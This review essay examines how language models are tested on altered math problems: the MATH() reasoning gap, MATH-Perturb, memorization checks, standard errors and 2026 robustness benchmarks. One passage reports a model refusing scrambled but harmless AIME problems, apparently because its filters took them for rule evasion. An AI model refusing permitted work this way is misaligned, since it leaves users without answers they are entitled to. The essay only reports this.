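Requiring immediate answers probably widened the gap, because a model that can't do a long calculation gets a larger share of its correct answers from recall and guesswork. Srivastava and colleagues expected chain of thought to reduce the gap and planned to test this after rewriting the rest of MATH. They also could not tell whether the commercial models had access to a calculator, which would have made those models' gaps smaller than those of the open models.

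Claude 2.1 and the Mistral models often wrote out their steps anyway, in a form that the grading program handled badly. Two Mistral models have the largest reported gaps, so formatting may account for much of the highest figure, 80.31%. The grader also rejected answers that a person would accept, such as "9 choose 2" instead of 36, or a correct number inside a full sentence.

Grading errors compound under the strict rule. If the grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers at random, a model that solves every problem still shows a gap of $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%.

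### New versions that are harder or faulty

The clearest example of a faulty rewrite is one that Srivastava and colleagues present as evidence against GPT-4. In the original problem, one spinner has the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another has 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The task is to find the probability that the product of the two spins is a two-digit even number. Seven of the 20 products qualify, so the answer is 7/20. GPT-4 solved this but answered "NO SOLUTION" to all three new versions, the response its instructions required when it did not know. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that its success on the original was spurious.

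Their program suggests another explanation, because "NO SOLUTION" is a reasonable reply to many of the questions it can generate. The program starts with four numbers for the first spinner and then adds up to five more, but the question always describes the spinner as having four equal sections. If the program is equally likely to add zero, one, two, three, four or five numbers, five out of six versions are contradictory. The numbers can have up to five digits, and the product in the question can have up to ten. In one possible version, the spinner has "four equal sections labeled 4127, 5530, 88213, 7316, 2908 and 6641", and GPT-4 has to find the chance of an eight-digit even product. A question can require checking up to 45 products, many of them between five-digit numbers, and GPT-4 was not prompted to write any of them down.

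The printed SIXTEEN program contains typing errors that would stop it from running, so the code in the paper may differ from the code that produced the snapshots. The published snapshots would show how many of the actual spinner questions were faulty.

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their programs sometimes produced numbers of ten or more digits, which no model could reasonably handle, but they describe this as rare. Smaller increases in the size of the numbers can matter too. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-examined GSM-Symbolic, a similar benchmark with 50 new versions of each of 100 GSM-8K problems, and found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals. Only 8 of the 20 models they tested showed a statistically significant change in accuracy, and the larger numbers could account for the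 change in half of those cases. Those are grade-school problems, so the result does not carry over directly to MATH(), but the same analysis could be done there.

Calculation errors are common even without larger numbers. *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions* (2025), which also varies the numbers in MATH problems, attributes about a quarter of the models' errors on the original problems to calculation rather than logic. A single gap figure does not separate the two kinds of error.

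Correcting the answer key also widened the gap. The original key for $\sqrt{3x+6} = x+2$ gave only $x = 1$, although $x = -2$ is also a solution. A model that answered only $x = 1$ was marked right under the original key and wrong after Srivastava and colleagues corrected it. The model might have memorized the faulty answer or made the same mistake as whoever wrote the key.

Other new versions were too easy. In one original problem, $\sec x - \tan x = 2$ and the task is to find $\sec x + \tan x$. The product of the two expressions is always 1, so the answer is 1/2. Srivastava and colleagues call their rewrite of this problem naive because it only adds a factor. A model that remembers the original can probably adapt the answer without understanding why it is right. They thought such cases were rare, but each one makes the gap look smaller than it is.

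The 302 rewritten problems that GPT-4 solved in every version are mostly simple. Srivastava and colleagues classed 108 of them as plain calculation and 48 as arithmetic equations, and found only 15 very surprising. One of the 15 asks for the minimum of $t/\sqrt{t-3}$ for $t > 3$. Substituting $u = \sqrt{t-3}$ turns the expression into $u + 3/u$, which is never less than $2\sqrt{3}$. GPT-4 solved this problem and all its new versions without being asked to show its work, so it had learned at least some methods that still work when the numbers change.

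### Later results on MATH()

Later, much higher scores on MATH() can't be compared with GPT-4's 10.82%. LLM Stats' *FunctionalMATH*, a public leaderboard, lists two results that Google reported for its own models, 64.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 53.6% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. It is unclear from the leaderboard whether these scores are averages over new versions or require every version to be correct. It also lists no static accuracy on the same problems, so the gap can't be calculated. If Google used the original 2,060 problems, they are also easier than MATH as a whole, because at least one 2023 model had solved each of them without being asked to show its working.

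Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) used MATH() to compare training data in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*. They trained Google's Gemma models on solutions to MATH problems written by either a smaller or a larger model, with the same computing budget for both. They then checked whether the advantage of the smaller model's solutions carried over to MATH(), using ordinary accuracy and majority votes. For Gemma-7B it did, with a relative advantage of 5.8% on MATH and 5.8% to 6.5% on MATH(). For the largest model, Gemma2-27B, a 4.3% advantage on MATH mostly disappeared on MATH(). These results show whether one training method beats another on new versions of the problems, but not how far either model's accuracy falls from the originals.

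The term "reasoning gap" now has more than one meaning. *UGMathBench* (2025), a set of undergraduate problems in several randomized versions, defines it as average accuracy over all versions minus the share of problems solved in every version. This gap measures how consistent a model is. It involves no comparison with a familiar original, so a model could have a large gap without having seen any of the test problems. When newer models show much smaller drops on rewritten problems, readers first need to check which measure the testers used.

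## How to test a model on altered and new problems

In 2022, Lewkowycz and colleagues tested Minerva on altered MATH problems. They randomly picked twenty problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved by majority vote, and changed either the wording or the numbers by hand. For each problem, they compared the share of the model's sampled solutions that were correct before and after the change. The two shares were correlated, and the model did not clearly do better on the originals.

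Problems that the model had solved were the right ones to alter, because any memorized answers would be among them. But twenty problems are too few to rule out much. If Minerva had memorized one in ten of the problems it solved, a random twenty would include none of them with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. The test is decent evidence that memorization was not the main source of Minerva's 43.4% score, but it could easily have missed that much memorization, which would account for about four points. Two other checks also suggested that memorization was not the main source. The researchers took the 100 problems that the model had solved most confidently and found no copies among the 250 closest matches in the mathematical web pages in its training data. Discarding solutions that resembled the official ones also hardly changed the model's majority-vote accuracy.

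### Simple and hard perturbations

Changing only the numbers in a problem tests whether a model can repeat a method, but not whether it checks that the method applies. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests both. It takes 279 Level 5 problems, 164 from the official training set and 115 from the test set, and adds two new versions of each: a simple perturbation, which leaves the original method valid, and a hard perturbation, a small change that makes the original method fail.

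Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote the new versions. They kept the edits as small as possible and made sure the answer changed, so a model could not score by repeating the original answer. A second annotator checked every answer, and the researchers rechecked each problem where the answer from o1-mini, a smaller model in OpenAI's o1 series, differed from the key. These checks make contradictory questions like the spinner problems in MATH() much less likely.

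In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three were in consecutive seats. There are $\binom{10}{3} = 120$ ways to choose three people. Ten of these are consecutive, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the answer is $10/120 = 1/12$. Changing ten people to twelve would be a simple perturbation, because the same steps give $12/220 = 3/55$.

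In the hard version, the three people present in a specific order. The first presenter must have been sitting next to the second, and the second next to the third. Order now matters, so there are $10 \times 9 \times 8 = 720$ outcomes. The second presenter has to be the one in the middle. There are ten choices for that person and two ways to assign the neighbors, which gives

$$\frac{10 \times 2}{720} = \frac{1}{36}.$$

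Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced this to the original problem. It correctly noted that all three people must sit together, ignored who had to be in the middle, and answered 1/12. It answered correctly in 10 of 20 attempts, and about three of the ten wrong answers contained this mistake.

The table shows accuracy on the full set for five of the 18 models. Each model wrote out its steps. None could use tools, because a short search program can solve many of these problems.

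| Model | Original | Simple perturbation | Hard perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions than on the originals. Huang and colleagues report a 16.49% drop for o1-mini, which is the percentage-point difference between its scores on the simple and hard versions. The reasoning gap is usually quoted as the relative drop from the score on the original problems, which is 17% for o1-mini, 40% for GPT-4 Turbo and 73% for Llama.

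Most models scored only slightly lower on the simple versions. Huang and colleagues did not see the falls of 58% to 80% that Srivastava and colleagues reported in 2024, and they take this as a sign that newer models are more robust. That is probably only part of the explanation. GPT-4 Turbo is closely related to GPT-4, yet its relative fall was 3% here, compared with 58% for GPT-4 in the earlier test. Unlike Srivastava and colleagues, Huang and colleagues asked for chain of thought and scored a single new version on its own.

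### Memorized training problems

The 279 problems come from both the official training set and the test set, which allows a more direct check for memorization. A model that has memorized the training problems should do better on the 164 originals from the training set than on their simple variants. It should show no such difference on the 115 from the test set unless those problems leaked.

| Model | Training originals | Their simple variants | Test originals | Their simple variants |
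|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% | 7.3% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 45.1% | 35.4% | 24.3% | 26.1% |
| NuminaMath-7B | 51.2% | 44.5% | 33.0% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 55.5% | 56.7% | 59.1% | 53.0% |
| o1-mini | 93.9% | 93.3% | 94.8% | 97.4% |

MetaMath-13B, a small open model specialized in mathematics, fits this pattern almost perfectly. Its accuracy was 32.3% on the original training problems and between 5% and 8% on every other set. If it can solve about 7.3% of such problems without having memorized them, and answers every memorized one correctly, it must have memorized about 27% of the training problems. o1-mini and GPT-4 Turbo did no better on the training problems than on the test problems, so the gap is not due to the training problems being easier.

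An official MATH score counts only test problems, so this memorization would not inflate MetaMath's score. But the result shows that simple perturbations can expose memorized problems. Llama and NuminaMath show a weaker form of the same pattern, and neither lost accuracy on the variants of the test problems.

Three stronger models lost more than five percentage points on those variants, but the set has only 115 problems. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved six fewer, GPT-4 Turbo seven fewer and Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight fewer, while Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, solved eight more. Memorization would not explain that gain, and the losses are no larger, so they may not be due to memorization either.

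### How to read a fall

Before explaining a fall, a reader should check whether it exceeds the sampling error. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ problems, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

GPT-4 Turbo's score of 57.0% on 279 problems has a standard error of 3.0 percentage points. If the originals and the variants were separate samples, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 4.2 points. GPT-4 Turbo's fall of 1.8 points on the simple versions is less than half a standard error and could easily be noise, while its fall of 22.6 points on the hard versions is more than five standard errors.

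A tester can do better by using the fact that each variant belongs to an original. Let $b$ be the number of problems that a model solved only in the original form and $f$ the number that it solved only in the altered form. The fall is $(b-f)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + f - \frac{(b-f)^2}{n}}.$$

In *Reasoning, Code, or Both*, Kutakh (2026) reported results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 altered problems from GSM-Symbolic, which is based on GSM-8K, not MATH. With chain of thought, accuracy fell from 97.9% on the original problems to 96.6% on the altered ones. The model failed the altered versions of 18 problems it had originally solved, and solved the altered versions of 5 it had originally missed. The standard error of the difference is 0.48 points with the paired formula and 0.73 if the two sets are treated as separate samples, so the 1.3-point fall looks significant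 only when the problems are paired.

Even the paired figure is too optimistic, because the altered problems come from only 100 originals. If a model misreads one original, it may fail many of its variants for the same reason. Długosz and colleagues avoided this error in their re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic by resampling whole groups of variants. They also retested the eight models that showed a significant change, using four other prompt formats. For five of these models, the change was not significant in any of the four formats. A model that had memorized the original questions should still do better on them when the format of the example solutions changes, so the drops in these five models' scores are poor evidence of memorization.

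The large drops in accuracy on the hard versions of MATH problems have a different complication, which is that these versions require harder mathematics. Annotators raised the degree of polynomials, replaced small numbers with ones too large for trial and error, or removed a symmetry that had simplified the original. A model that had never seen a contest problem would also lose accuracy on these versions, as would most students.

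To estimate how much of the fall came from memorized methods, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization, meaning that the model applied the original problem's method or assumed its conditions. o1-mini missed 60 hard problems. If memorization caused 40% of those errors, and the model would otherwise have solved those problems, its accuracy would have been 87% without memorization. Memorization would then account for a little over half of its fall from the originals. But because the sample had only 20 errors, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 20% and 60%, in which case memorization would account for between about a quarter and four fifths of the fall.

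The classification also involves judgment. One original problem asks for all integers $n$ with $\lfloor n^2/4 \rfloor - \lfloor n/2 \rfloor^2 = 2$, where the brackets mean rounding down. Splitting into even and odd $n$ gives $n = 5$. The hard version changes the 4 to a 9 and the 2 under $n$ to a 3, and asks only for the smallest solution. Its solutions are 10 and 13, so the answer is 10. o1-mini correctly solved the new equation by splitting the numbers by their remainder on division by 3, but gave both solutions in five of 20 attempts. The other 15 attempts were right. Huang and colleagues count the error as memorization of what the original asked for. It could also be an ordinary misreading of the question's last line, since many contest problems ask for all solutions.

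The models less often repeated the original answer itself. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of the errors on the hard versions matched the answer to the original problem. Huang and colleagues read the matching responses and found almost no recited text. A search for copied solutions would therefore miss most of the failures they describe.

The researchers also showed each model the original problem and its solution before the altered one. This helped nearly every model on the simple versions. On the hard versions, it corrected 24% to 40% of the large commercial models' errors, but it also made them miss problems they had solved before. For most models the net improvement was below 5%. The new mistakes suggest that a familiar solution can mislead a model, though some answers would have changed with any change to the prompt. Showing an unrelated problem instead would have separated the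 two effects.

### Robustness tests from 2026

The most recent robustness tests use problems from sources other than MATH. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests and scrambled the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics, such as by reversing the letters of each word or mixing two problems together word by word. Nearly all the prompts explained how to undo the scrambling. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and 53% for Nemotron-7B, two open-weight models.

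Claude 4.6 Opus's score fell by 52%, mostly because the model refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. They counted refusals as wrong answers, even though a refusal is not evidence about mathematical ability.

Difficulty reading the altered text also explains much of the drop in the open-weight models' scores. All the models did fairly well when the researchers replaced words with other words. The worst failures came when the researchers broke words into separate characters, which disrupts the tokens a model reads. When they wrote the 2024 problems in rows that ran alternately left to right and right to left, Gemini scored 99% and Qwen 16%. When the text ran up and down columns instead, Gemini scored 65% and Qwen about 1%. The researchers also counted answers longer than about 32,000 tokens as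 wrong, which penalizes models that need many tokens to decode the question. By comparison, Huang and colleagues allow DeepSeek-R1 up to 65,536 tokens on their leaderboard.

GPT-5.4's small drop in accuracy shows that its performance does not depend on the usual layout of a problem. The small drop doesn't rule out contamination, because a model that has unscrambled a published AIME problem can still recall the answer.

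Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) reported in *GSM-Symbolic* that adding an irrelevant clause to grade-school math problems caused large drops in accuracy, including one from 94.9% to 63.0% for GPT-4o. In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reran the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions with added clauses were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, and GPT-5.5 checked whether each clause was irrelevant.

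Only 117 of the 945 questions passed. Many of the rejected clauses could reasonably change the answer, such as a note that officials had reviewed three of a player's baskets and ruled them worth two points instead of three. On the unfiltered questions, accuracy fell about as much in the rerun as in 2024. On the 117 clear questions, it fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the falls was statistically significant. Much of the 2024 effect may therefore have come from ambiguous questions. However, the filter may also have removed the most tempting distractions, and 117 questions are too few to detect a fall of a few points.

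Models remain inconsistent even when their average accuracy is very high. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. None of the questions come from MATH, and many involve pictures. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

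As with the reasoning gap, the strict scoring rule explains some of that difference. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly has only an 89% chance of getting all four variants right, even without repeated tries. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions based on ones that a recent model had got wrong at least once, so the test concentrates on known weaknesses. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which limits what the result implies about contest mathematics. Because the researchers wrote new questions for the test, the inconsistency can occur even if no original question leaked.

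### New and private problems

Testing a model on problems written after its training data ends avoids both leaked problems and the difficulty of making fair variants of existing ones. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports results on one new problem set and one private set.

| Test | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 17.5% | 88.0% |
| HiddenMath-Hard | 44.3% | 80.5% |

The pretraining data for Gemini 2.5 Pro ended in January 2025, and the 2025 AIME took place in February. The cutoff does not cover later stages of training, so it can't completely rule out that the model trained on the contest problems. Google wrote HiddenMath and keeps it private, which protects it from web leaks but also prevents outsiders from checking the problems or the grading. The two tests have different weaknesses, and both show a very large improvement. With only 30 AIME problems a year,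 a score of 88% has a standard error of about 6 points, which is small next to a gain of 70 points.

Much of the gain probably comes from longer reasoning. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro, unlike Gemini 1.5 Pro, to work through a problem at length before it answers. This makes a real difference on unfamiliar problems, and recall of MATH problems can't explain that difference.

Outside testers found similarly high scores. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* reports that Grok 4 scored 88% overall on the 2025 AIME, the 2025 HMMT (a contest run by Harvard and MIT students) and two mock AIME contests. Only four of the 105 problems had never been solved by any model. xAI, which makes Grok, paid for the evaluation, but Epoch AI kept editorial control. Grok 4 came out after these contests, so its scores are weaker evidence than Gemini's about performance on unseen problems.

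The solutions also show what kind of method the models use. One AIME problem rotates the parabola $y = x^2 - 4$ by 60° around the origin and asks where it meets the original in the fourth quadrant. A contestant may notice that the rotation has the same effect as a reflection, so the point must lie on the line of reflection. Grok 4 and other leading models instead work out the equation of the rotated curve and solve a fourth-degree equation. If the parabola were $y = x^2 + x - 4$, it would no longer be symmetric about the vertical axis and the reflection method would fail, but the long calculation would still work. A model that relies on general calculation may therefore be less vulnerable to hard perturbations than one that has learned contest shortcuts.

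Some recent work goes beyond contest problems. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2026 OpenAI result that made AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. No training text could have contained a new result like this.
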